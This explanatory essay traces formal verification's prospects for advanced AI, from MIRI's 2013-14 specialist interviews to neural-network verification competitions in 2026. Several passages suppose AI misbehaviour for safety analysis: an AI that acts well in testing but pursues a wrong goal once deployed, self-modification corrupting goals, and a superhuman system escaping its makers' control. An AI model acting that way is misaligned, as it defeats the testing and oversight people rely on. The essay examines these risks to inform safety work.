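# How formal-verification specialists judged the prospects of verifying advanced AI around 2013

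## Who was asked, and what formal verification is

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system, or a model of it, satisfies a specification, which is a precise written statement of how the system must behave. Engineers use it where a failure could kill people or destroy something expensive, such as in operating-system kernels, train control, aircraft and spacecraft. In 2013 and 2014 Luke Muehlhauser questioned specialists in this and related fields. He was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in California concerned with the long-term dangers of AI. He wanted to know whether methods that work on a kernel could work on a system that learns, acts on its own or rewrites its own program.

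### What a proof adds to a test

A simple example is a program that computes the absolute value of a whole number x. It returns −x if x is below zero and x otherwise. The specification requires that the result is never negative and that it is either x or −x. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns 0 would satisfy the specification, so even a specification this simple needs careful wording. A tester who tries 7, 0 and −7 gets 7, 0 and 7, so the program passes.

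On a chip that stores numbers in eight bits, x lies between −128 and 127. Since the chip cannot represent +128, the negative of −128 wraps round to −128, and the program returns a negative number. The program fails on only this one input in 256, so a tester who draws ten inputs at random will miss the error about 96 times in 100. A 64-bit chip has the same flaw at the bottom of its range, and a billion random inputs have roughly one chance in eighteen billion of finding it.

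Someone who tries to prove the program correct finds the problem by working through two cases. If x is zero or more, the program returns x, and both clauses hold. If x is negative, the program returns −x, and the proof requires −x to fit into eight bits. That is true from −1 down to −127 but false for −128, so the proof fails there. If the specification adds the condition that nobody calls the program with −128, the proof covers all 255 remaining inputs at once.

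A proof about ordinary whole numbers, which include +128, would have succeeded from the start, but it would not have applied to the chip. Checking that the model fits the world, and that the specification fits what people want, is a separate job called formal validation. André Platzer, one of Muehlhauser's interviewees, explained the difference in MIRI's *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014). Verification checks whether one built the system right, and validation checks whether one built the right system.

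Emil Vassev, who works on spacecraft software, says in MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification* that formal methods complement testing rather than replace it, because engineers can precisely specify a wrong requirement. Another specialist MIRI interviewed says that specifications need debugging as much as programs do. He thinks checking a program against its specification on many random inputs gives much of the benefit with little effort. In *How Does Formal Verification Affect Software Testing?*, the computer scientist John Regehr expects the main long-run appeal of proof to be cheaper software rather than fewer bugs. Once the first proof exists, he reasons, re-proving a program after a small change could take little work.

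### Enumerating states and reasoning about them

Formal verification has two main techniques. Model checking automatically checks whether a property holds in every state that a model of the system can reach. Deductive verification proves the property by logical inference, usually with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof and finds some of the steps itself.

For example, a plant might have n pumps, each either on or off. Pumps 1 and 2 share a pipe too weak for both, so the control software starts one of them only when the other is off. Operators may switch the remaining pumps at any time. The property to prove is that pumps 1 and 2 never run together.

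A model checker starts from the state with every pump off and follows every permitted switch. It repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. The difficulty is that n on-off components have 2ⁿ combinations.

| Pumps | Combinations | Time at a billion states a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
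| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |

The rule about pumps 1 and 2 excludes a quarter of the combinations, which hardly helps. This exponential growth is known as the state explosion, and Vassev, in MIRI's interview, calls it the main issue facing model checking. Researchers have made it possible to check larger systems, for instance with symbolic methods that handle a large set of states as one formula, but the number of states still grows exponentially.

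A deductive proof does not depend on the number of pumps. The property could break only if pump 1 started while pump 2 was running, or the reverse, and the rule forbids both. Since the property holds at the start and no permitted event breaks it, it always holds, whether there are eight pumps or eight million. But somebody has to find the argument, and in real software the fact that stays true through every step is seldom so obvious. Vassev also points to a limit on automation. The logics in question are only semi-decidable, which means that a search will eventually find a proof if one exists but may run for ever if none does.

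Abstraction has some of the advantages of both. Removing pumps 3 to n from the model leaves only three reachable states, which any laptop can check immediately. Vassev considers abstraction the most efficient remedy for state explosion, but warns that a coarse model may no longer represent the system. For example, if pump 3 feeds the same weak pipe, the pipe still bursts even though the three-state proof is correct.

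"Pumps 1 and 2 never run together" is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. "Pump 1 eventually gets its turn" is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. A controller that never starts any pump satisfies the safety property but not the liveness property. Similarly, if a specification for a harmless AI only lists harms, an AI that does nothing could satisfy it.

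### Why MIRI wanted to know

For most of its history, MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had worked on strategy research, community-building and rationality training. Early in 2013 it turned to technical research on what its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, meaning a powerful AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way. It held research workshops in July, November and December, as Muehlhauser reported on MIRI's blog.

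Muehlhauser explained the change in a conversation on 27 October 2013, and MIRI (2014) released an edited and paraphrased transcript the following January. He gave several reasons, none of which favoured proof in particular. He thought nobody else would start the work, and he expected that only people trying to build such systems could answer some of the strategic questions. He also said that technical problems attracted stronger minds and more interest from academics than strategy did, and that other organisations had by then taken over the community work.

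That argument came from Yudkowsky, who began with the limits of testing. He accepted statistical guarantees when their assumptions held. If trials are independent draws from one barrel and a thousand have gone well, the chance that the next will fail is less than 1 in 1,000 (Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no prior knowledge of the barrel, gives 1 in 1,002). But an AI that has behaved well ten thousand times in simulation is drawing from a different barrel once it acts in the real world. His example was an AI that makes people happy because it has no other way to make them smile. Despite its spotless record, it stops making them happy once it can produce smiles directly.

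He had a second worry, about systems that modify themselves. Each change to the program is a chance to corrupt the system's purpose, and the chances accumulate. Suppose each modification carries an independent risk of one in a thousand. After a thousand modifications the probability that nothing has gone wrong is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%; after ten thousand it is below one in twenty thousand. Yudkowsky therefore wanted something at the core of self-modification that always works, "because it is like theorem-proving". (Whether a system can consistently trust its own proofs is a further problem in logic.)

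He proposed to prove theorems about the reasoning process, which could itself be probabilistic, rather than about the outside world. He said first-order logic, the standard language of mathematical proof, is a poor fit for an uncertain environment. Muehlhauser added that engineers who verified software agents already did something similar. They proved theorems about certain core parts of the agents' decision-making and did not try to verify the agents against the outside world.

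MIRI's published case also rested on the stakes and generality of advanced AI. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) urged caution with any system smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, because such a system could develop its own means of control. MIRI's *Groundwork AI safety engineering* (2014) argued that people will want to use a general AI in an ever wider range of environments, which makes it hard to construct valid sandbox tests (trials in a sealed-off setting) and valid requirements specifications. The difficulty with specifications is also a problem for formal verification, because a proof based on an inadequate specification proves the wrong thing.

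The strongest statement of the view came slightly later, from outside MIRI, in Omohundro's *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015). Omohundro argued that nobody should deploy an advanced system without a very convincing argument for its safety, and that such an argument, if rigorously correct, is a mathematical proof. He added that there appears to be no other path. The second claim is too hasty, because a convincing argument about a physical machine also depends on empirical premises that mathematics cannot supply, such as that a sensor reads correctly or an alloy holds. People board airliners on the basis of arguments that combine proof, tests and operating records.

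### What the sceptics said

Three people had come to the October meeting with doubts: Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; Dario Amodei, a post-doc in biophysics at Stanford who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic; and Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell. As Amodei framed the dispute, everybody agreed that a general AI is far harder to predict than a Mars rover, but they disagreed about whether that should push people towards formal guarantees or away from them and towards statistics.

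In the summary of disagreements that MIRI (2014) published with each side's wording, Steinhardt holds that statistical approaches can be very robust without strong assumptions, and that logical ones are unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. He also disliked the rover analogy, because engineers could give guarantees about a rover thanks to its very restricted surroundings, there being little else in space. He thought Yudkowsky's smile-maker was too dysfunctional to be dangerous, because a system that failed whenever its circumstances changed would never reach human-level intelligence.

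Yudkowsky replied to this last point that the world corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals. An AI that thinks objects fall upwards soon fails at everything, whereas one that pursues the wrong goal can be highly competent. This answers Steinhardt's argument, which shows only that a capable AI needs an accurate picture of the world. But it doesn't justify theorem-proving, because a proof that an AI will preserve its goals through every modification offers no reassurance if those goals were wrong from the start.

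Amodei doubted that every part of an AI had to be rigorously understood. Researchers were building perception systems whose internals nobody understood, and he did not see why an AI containing such a module must be dangerous. Yudkowsky partly agreed. According to MIRI's transcript, he was basically happy to put a statistical vision module into a Friendly AI, provided it only formed beliefs and took no part in decisions about self-modification. He was alarmed instead by parts that choose policies, and by then-current algorithms running on vastly larger computers. Amodei thought the whole disagreement hinged on how far people could hope to understand the internals of such systems.

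Karnofsky agreed that the problems were extremely hard and concluded that people should postpone much of the work until they could use more advanced AI as a tool. Yudkowsky doubted that there would be time, or that an AI useful enough to help would also be safe enough to consult.

Steinhardt returned to the subject with Muehlhauser on 21 January 2014, in a shorter conversation that MIRI (2014) also published in paraphrase. He did not think it "a slam-dunk that we need to prove systems are safe". He said researchers in program analysis were already fairly good at proving that a program meets a formal requirement. In his view, it was much harder to write a formal requirement that matches what people intuitively want, and few researchers worked on this because they saw no good approach. Even so, when asked where he would steer talented researchers, he named this problem first, and then more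 flexible verification that mixes logic with probability.

By then Muehlhauser had a more modest proposal than Omohundro's. He suggested that an AI could use whatever methods work for vision and movement, around a small core of decision-making software that engineers verify rigorously. His model for the core was seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines of code that a team under Gerwin Klein had proved correct. He could imagine a verified core a few orders of magnitude larger within a couple of decades. He argued that testing alone would not be enough, because a self-improving AI might be too capable for its makers to test it, switch it off, adjust it and test again. He admitted that verifying the core would not settle which values the AI should have.

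Towards the end of the October meeting, he suggested looking at the standard view among people who work on safety-critical systems. Some of his contacts seemed to think that AI would need fewer guarantees than those people already demanded of an autopilot. Nobody took up the suggestion, and the discussion moved on to utility functions. Eleven weeks later, MIRI published Muehlhauser's exchange with Kathleen Fisher, who ran a programme on high-assurance vehicles at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency.

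### The interviews as evidence

Most of the exchanges appeared between late 2013 and mid-2014, as written questions and answers on MIRI's blog. Nine of them deal most directly with whether advanced AI could be verified by proof.

| Specialist | Field | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Kathleen Fisher, DARPA | programming languages, high-assurance systems | 10 January 2014 |
| Emil Vassev, University of Limerick | self-adaptive and spacecraft software | by mid-February 2014 |
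| Gerwin Klein, NICTA (Australia) | operating-system kernels | by mid-February 2014 |
| André Platzer, Carnegie Mellon | software that controls physical motion | 15 February 2014 |
| Johann Schumann, NASA Ames | aerospace and adaptive software | 24 May 2014 |
| Michael Fisher, University of Liverpool | logic, autonomous systems | 2013–14 |
| Sandor Veres | control of autonomous robots | 2013–14 |
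| Diana Spears | agents that learn | 2013–14 |
| Jonathan Millen | computer security | 2013–14 |

The series also included Robert Constable of Cornell, who explained programs that are correct by construction in MIRI's *Robert Constable on correct-by-construction programming* (2014). It covered more distant subjects too, such as quantum computing.

Muehlhauser picked the experts rather than drawing a sample, and no two people answered the same full set of questions. Nine matching answers would therefore not show how common a view was among verification specialists, let alone among AI researchers. People who have spent their careers on proofs are also likely to favor them.

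The questions also influenced the answers considerably. Muehlhauser often quoted a long passage, drew a conclusion from it and asked for a reaction. In the exchange that MIRI published with Kathleen Fisher, he described at length his theory that a verifiably safe AI has to be built in a more serial fashion than an ordinary one, then asked whether she had the same impression. She called his assessment accurate, but her own explanation was more limited. She said that code is a lot easier to write when many behaviours are acceptable and misbehaviour does little damage. Her support for the serial theory therefore consisted mostly of agreeing with Muehlhauser's account of it.

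The answers were also not independent. Muehlhauser asked Klein a question about probabilistic guarantees that he had already asked Vassev, and MIRI's text of the interview shows that Klein began by praising Vassev's answer. But the interviewees did not simply accept what was put to them. When Muehlhauser told Klein that his own framing of an issue might be wrong, Klein reframed it. Platzer declined to accept a prediction, quoted to him from an earlier author, that autonomous robots would need decision theory. The interviewees' reasons, which a reader can check, are much more useful than the amount of agreement among them.

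### Two cultures

Many of the questions reflect a distinction that Muehlhauser described to Vassev in MIRI's interview. In talking to AI scientists, he had noticed at least two "cultures" of system safety. People in the first point out that systems simple enough for formal methods are limited, and they advise developers to build something that works by ordinary means and make it safe near the end. People in the second think strong guarantees are generally possible only for a system designed with safety in mind from the start. Most of the machine-learning researchers he spoke to seemed to belong to the first group, and Kathleen Fisher and others in safety-critical work to the second, though he gave no numbers.

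Vassev agreed, with qualifications. He said that both approaches have their niche and differ mainly in how important the safety requirements are. He leaned towards the second because of his own line of work, explaining that safety is an especially important source of requirements for many NASA and European Space Agency systems. That is a judgment about which projects justify the effort, so someone who builds film recommendations could still reasonably belong to the first culture. He also said that both cultures lean towards formal methods, which is hard to reconcile with Muehlhauser's description of the first and would have surprised most machine-learning researchers of the time.

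Steinhardt fits neither camp. At the October meeting he had said that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in a system's development they can add it. On that view, building safety in from the start needs the least research and the most persuasion, since every project's builders would have to adopt it at the outset.

The best support for the second culture in these exchanges comes from Kathleen Fisher, who told MIRI that verifying existing code is much harder than verifying code written with verification in mind. One reason she gave is that many of the facts that must hold for a program to be correct exist only in the programmer's head, and recovering them later can take a very long time.

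## Muehlhauser's 2013 analysis of transparency, and proofs about neural networks

Kathleen Fisher's point about facts that exist only in a programmer's head applies to code that a programmer wrote. The designers of a neural network arrange simple arithmetic units, called neurons, in layers, but a training algorithm adjusts the numbers that connect them (the weights) until the outputs fit a set of examples. So the facts that would explain why the trained network works were never in anyone's head. Muehlhauser had written about this problem in a MIRI blog post, *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, on 25 August 2013.

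### The common view

Muehlhauser found it hard to say what the field's consensus was, so he described one common view. In this view, engineers can gain some confidence in any system through black-box testing, in which they feed it inputs and watch the outputs. If they can also see inside the system and understand what they see, they can check it in more ways. But many of the most useful AI methods are among the hardest to see into.

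Muehlhauser relies mainly on Nusser, who wrote in 2009 about machine learning in safety-related applications. Nusser reports that specialists in those fields distrust neural networks, even ones that are very accurate on the available data, because they can't feasibly prove that the networks will do well on every possible combination of inputs. Nusser adds that neural networks and support vector machines predict well but are hard to interpret, while decision trees, rule systems and linear models are easy to interpret but usually predict less well.

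Muehlhauser wanted reliability to take priority over capability in safety-critical systems, and above all in artificial general intelligence. He saw an opportunity to invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways to make opaque ones more transparent.

The evidence in MIRI's post consists almost entirely of quotations from specialists. Muehlhauser cites one graph, by Schultz and Cronin (2003), that plots a handful of methods by flexibility and transparency, and he says the sample is tiny. So the post documents what safety engineers believed, but it doesn't measure how much transparency improves reliability.

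The common view also confuses being able to read a system's contents with being able to understand them. In a footnote, Muehlhauser wrote that a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer copy of a human brain, would be mostly a black box even though people could search every bit of it. A neural network is in the same position, since anyone who has the file can read every weight. A program that constructs proofs has to read the weights but does not have to understand them.

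### Learned, evolved and written systems

Muehlhauser reviewed three families of AI methods and found the largest, machine learning, among the least transparent. Rodvold (1999) explains that developers learn little about why a neural network produced a given result by inspecting its weights and connections. Kurd (2005) attributes this to the network's behaviour being spread across weights and links that mean little to an observer.

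Decision trees and Bayesian networks are exceptions. A decision tree is a chain of questions that an auditor can read from top to bottom, and a Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with probabilities attached to the links. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2013) call both much more transparent than a complicated neural network. Muehlhauser cautioned in another footnote that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no clearer than a large neural network. He also mentioned Taylor (2005), who suggests extracting readable rules from a neural network so that engineers can analyse the rules formally. A proof about the extracted rules only covers the network where the two agree.

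Evolutionary algorithms produce candidate solutions by semi-random mutation and recombination and keep the ones that score well. Mitchell (1998) says evolved programs are often long and full of irrelevant parts, which can make it almost impossible to find the core by hand. Fleming and Purshouse (2002) object that the process is random and doesn't guarantee adequate results. Their objection is weaker than Mitchell's, because once the search has finished, the winning candidate is a fixed program that engineers can test or verify like any other. The randomness matters only if the program keeps evolving while in use.

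In logical methods, people write the system's knowledge and rules of reasoning as statements with an exact meaning. Galliers (1988) argues that readers can examine such a theory and check it for inconsistencies, whereas the important properties of ordinary code are often implicit in the whole and impossible to study one at a time. Some logical systems also allow formal verification.

Muehlhauser also acknowledged the limits of logic. He quoted at length from Fox (1993), who thought formal design methods were hard to use, slow and perhaps practical only for relatively modest applications. Fox's deeper objection was that a proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards the system will meet in use. This is difficult even for a closed system, whose designer can in principle know every relevant parameter, and Fox considered all systems open to some degree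 because unpredictable events happen around them. Verification also assumes that nothing outside the software disturbs it while it runs, but Fox listed several things that do, such as transient faults that corrupt data, user errors and incompatible software versions.

Fox did not think that adding other methods would solve this. Hazard analysis, testing and fault-tolerant design also require the design team to predict the circumstances of use far in advance, which he called unrealistic. His objection therefore applies to every safety argument completed before a system goes into service, whether the argument rests on testing or proof, and whether the system uses neural networks or logic.

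Bowen and Hinchey (1995) add that most successful projects had applied formal methods only to critical portions of a system. Even in CICS, often cited as a major success for formal methods, the developers applied them to only about a tenth of the system.

### Open questions and objections

Muehlhauser ended with three open questions, the first of which was how transparency changes with scale. A logical system of 200 rules might be clearer than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes, but he was not sure this would still hold with 100,000 of each. One can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of a statement. He later asked Klein and Michael Fisher the question about scale.

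Then he asked whether the categories mean much, given that people can in principle express the same probabilistic model in logic or as a Bayesian network. Finally, he asked how much transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the interface people use to inspect it. In a footnote he cited Iran Air Flight 655, which US forces shot down in 1988 partly because the missile system on the USS *Vincennes* had an unclear interface.

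He also posted a summary, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, on the discussion forum LessWrong and asked for comments. One commenter suspected that people were pursuing transparency for its own sake, and argued that the real goal was safety and that transparency would not help with a sufficiently complex system. The commenter suggested building in layers and verifying each one, or choosing designs that are easier to check than to build, just as checking that a list is sorted is easier than sorting it. Somebody replied, correctly, that verifying each layer already requires access to the system's structure. The suggestion to choose designs that are easy to check is better, though another participant said they had never seen a software system that was as easy to verify as to build.

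A different commenter thought transparency could do harm, because reviewers who see the source code learn from its comments and variable names what each part is supposed to do, and then skip tests they would otherwise have written. The commenter wanted two teams to build the system separately and attack each other's finished programs without seeing the code. A reply gave the example of quicksort, a standard sorting method that runs fast on a thousand random lists, although an attacker who reads the program can design a list that makes it extremely slow. The critic answered that serious black-box testers would not use only random lists.

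It is reasonable to worry that variable names will influence human reviewers, but they do not affect a mechanical proof. Black-box testers would find the bad list only if they already knew where quicksort is weak, which requires knowing how it works internally.

One commenter proposed that transparency is the ability to write down valid proofs of how a system behaves, and expected that even the best imaginable tool for training neural networks would produce a black box unless it also supplied a formal model of the network's behaviour. Another asked how sure Muehlhauser was that a transparent program could be powerful enough for MIRI's purposes. That question has proved the most relevant in the thread, because the leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks and the field therefore did not take the route Muehlhauser recommended.

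### An early proof about a neural network

Three years before the post, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published a method for proving properties of a trained network. Muehlhauser cited a later paper of theirs in a footnote and interviewed Tacchella, an associate professor at the University of Genoa, the following spring.

In *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Tacchella explains that a trained network is a mathematical function, so in principle one can reason about it like any other. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds the results, and passes the total through a curve called an activation function. The curves in common use at the time, such as the logistic function, make this reasoning difficult because no procedure can settle every question in a logic that includes them.

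Pulina and Tacchella therefore replaced the network f with a coarser one, F, that works on intervals. Given a range of inputs, F returns a range guaranteed to contain every output f could produce. They then used a solver to try to prove that F's output always stayed between a lower and an upper limit. If it did, f also stayed within the limits. If it didn't, the solver returned a range of inputs for which F went outside them, and they tested f on inputs from that range. Any input that took f itself outside the limits revealed a real fault. If they found none, they attributed the failure to F's coarseness, made F finer and started again. Tacchella admitted that this loop might never end, but in practice a reasonable number of refinements was often enough.

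Their test case was a robot arm with six joints. The network predicted the position of the arm's tip from the joint angles, and they proved that its predictions stayed within a safe region. The network had three neurons in its middle layer and had learned from 141 examples. A reviewer of the paper, in *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), found the network tiny by the standards of the time and the property rather boring, since a programmer could simply clamp the output to the permitted range. The reviewer also noted that geometry gives the tip's exact position.

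Clamping would not make the arm safe, however, because it would change the prediction without moving the arm. The proof has the same weakness, because it shows only that the network never predicts a position outside the safe region. Even a network that was badly wrong about the arm's position could have that property.

Muehlhauser asked whether the method had made the network more transparent. Tacchella said it had, but only in a behavioural sense. The user learns whether the network meets its specification, but not which neuron implements which rule. If the network fails, the user also sees inputs on which it fails. So by 2010 researchers could prove something about a network on all its inputs without understanding it. Nusser's statement that this was not feasible needed a qualification about size, as did the common view linking proof to understanding.

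### Why the cases multiply

Most later work deals with networks that use a simpler activation function called ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Two such neurons are enough to show both the method and its main difficulty. Take the network

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

where x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the specification requires y ≤ 1.5.

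Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for the second, and adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification. For y to equal 2, both neurons would have to return 1 at once, which is impossible because x₁ and x₂ cannot each exceed the other.

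Splitting into cases recovers the lost information. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron returns 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first neuron returns 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The true maximum is 1, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so the specification holds.

A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive and off otherwise, so n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. For 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, the same combinatorial explosion as in model checking a system with 300 pumps. Many combinations are impossible, such as both neurons being on in the example, and a neuron that stays on throughout the range being checked doesn't have to be split into two cases. But no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

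A set of test problems by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), shows why. Manino turns logical puzzles into networks. The puzzle is to determine whether up to 100 true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", holds. A ReLU neuron can represent a clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) equals 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. Further neurons can rule out values between 0 and 1, for instance by computing x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A verifier that can determine whether the network ever reaches a certain output can therefore solve the puzzle. For over fifty years, computer scientists have looked for a method that solves all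 such puzzles quickly, and most doubt that one exists.

Verifiers make progress by splitting less often. One way is to use sloping bounds instead of constant ones. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons in the example gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1,

because the x terms cancel. The verifier gets the exact answer without any split, since the sloping bounds remember that the two neurons depend on the same inputs. On a real network such bounds are usually still too loose somewhere, and the verifier then splits a neuron into its two cases and computes new bounds for each. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools of 2025 and 2026 combine these two steps and run them on graphics processors.

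### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and three co-authors presented Reluplex, a solver that put off splitting neurons for as long as it could. They tried it on 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. One property they checked was that the network does not report that the way is clear when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and some did not finish.

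These networks, known as ACAS Xu, are now an easy test. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues posed 186 questions about whether a network obeys a given rule, and three tools answered all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The tools proved that the network obeys the rule in 139 cases and found an input that breaks it in the other 47.

The competition has taken place every year since 2020. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and eleven in 2026. α,β-CROWN won in 2026, and its developers had already won four years in a row by 2024 (Wyllie, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, 2024). Huan Zhang, who leads them at the University of Illinois, says in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that the networks verifiers can handle grew from a few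 hundred neurons to millions in five years.

The table gives the best result by any single tool on six of the 2026 problem sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
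| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Image classifiers (MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The number of inputs to a neural network can matter as much as the number of parts in determining how hard it is to verify, which bears on Muehlhauser's question about scale. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters (the weights and similar trained numbers), yet the best tools settled 20 of 21 questions about them, partly because each network takes only five inputs. A verifier can halve the range of each of the five inputs and get 32 smaller problems. Doing the same to all 3,072 inputs of an image classifier would give about 10⁹²⁵.

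α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. That percentage does not describe neural networks in general, because some organisers of problem sets removed the easy cases beforehand, and most of the networks are small or simplified for the purpose.

The verifiers also have bugs. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a correct one, yet eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the judges counted as wrong or unsupported. The winner gave one such answer, and the lowest-ranked tool gave 955, mostly because of a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. Judges can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can catch a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they know the answer in advance. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that others can verify.

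Rounding causes another problem because many verifiers use exact real numbers in their calculations, while the network runs with limited precision, and the two can give different results near a boundary. The absolute-value proof has the same problem, since it is about ordinary whole numbers and the chip has only eight bits.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, came from two people at Stony Brook University who had the AI programming tool Claude Code write it over two months. The judges recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck. In 2013 Karnofsky had suggested leaving much of the safety work until better AI could help with it, and AI can now help with at least the building of verifiers.

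### What local robustness leaves out

Most of the image problems concern local robustness. Given an image x and a small number ε, the verifier has to prove that the network gives the same label to x and to every image whose values each differ from those of x by at most ε. If ε is 8/255, each colour value can change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

The property is useful because attackers can often make a classifier fail with changes that people don't notice. But it covers only the neighbourhood of one picture. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, and the neighbourhood contains at most 17 of the 256 levels of each, or about one part in 10³⁶¹⁸ of all possible images. Proofs for 10,000 test images would hardly increase that fraction. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since nearly all possible images are noise. Yet the images that matter to a self-driving car, such as all those with a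 pedestrian in the road, do not all lie within eight levels of the images in any test set, and nobody can define them in a formula.

Networks that are easy to prove things about tend to perform worse. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained specifically for provable robustness. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one of these classifiers labelled 57% of the test images correctly, and the verifier could prove the correct label robust at 8/255 for 35% of the test images. Ordinarily trained classifiers label well over 90% correctly, but usually without such a proof. This trade-off between performance and provability resembles Nusser's trade-off between performance and interpretability.

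The collision-avoidance proofs come closer to what people mean by safe. They cover whole regions of flight conditions, and a pilot would recognise the rule. An engineer can write down which situations count as dangerous because the five inputs have a physical meaning. The properties in the second row of the table also cover every state of a controlled system within given bounds. For images and text, the obstacle is therefore largely the difficulty of specifying what to prove, which faster verifiers would not remove.

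Daniel Neider of TU Dortmund, who works on formal guarantees for machine learning, makes this point in an interview (Neider and Steffen, *Let's Talk AI with Daniel Neider*). People use machine learning to avoid writing a specification, supplying examples instead and hoping that the result does something good. Verification then requires the formal description they avoided writing. Neider's group gets around this by putting other neural networks into the specification, for instance to check that a new network performs similarly to one that already performs very well. The image generators in the table are verified in a similar way. A second network estimates the distance to the vehicle in each generated picture, and the verifier proves that the estimate matches the distance requested. Any mistake in the second network carries over into the proof.

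Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University, one of the competition's organisers, also counts defining what an AI system should do among the practical problems. He said in an interview, *Let's Talk AI with Taylor T. Johnson* (Johnson and Steffen), that designers do not fully understand how the systems they build work. He treats verification as one layer of protection, alongside standards, regulation and the licensing of engineers.

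Tacchella had expected something similar for robots. He told Muehlhauser that checking a strongly autonomous robot before deployment would probably never be enough, because most of the situations it will meet are hard to frame in advance, and he wanted simple checks that keep running while the robot works. His commercial forecast was less accurate. He doubted that strongly autonomous robots would appear until somebody could show convincingly that they were harmless, and he thought formal analysis would be especially important in showing this. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and supported its safety claims mainly with simulation, road tests and driving records. Johnson and Steffen mention other companies that lost their testing permits over safety concerns, so the evidence of harmlessness was not always convincing.

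### Language models and interpretability

None of the problem sets that Ladner and colleagues describe contains a large language model. The closest in design are two small image classifiers built as transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and their makers also simplified them because transformers are hard to verify. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 2.3 million times as many. At least one group is working toward verifying larger models, judging by the title of a 2026 preprint by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, *ZonoGPT: Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models*.

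The set closest in subject is safeNLP, which deals with two safety questions about chatbots. One is whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical queries. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which are treated as the coordinates of a point. The set's makers generate variants of the sentence with the same meaning, convert those too, and draw the smallest box that contains all the points. A network of about 4,000 parameters then classifies points, and the verifier has to prove that the network gives every point in the box the same, correct label.

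The proof covers more than testing the variants one by one would, since the box contains infinitely many points. But it does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. A new way of asking "are you a robot?" may fall outside the box, and a sentence with a different meaning may fall inside it. The makers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger language systems. That seems a sensible goal, but it would not guarantee anything about what the larger system says once a question gets through.

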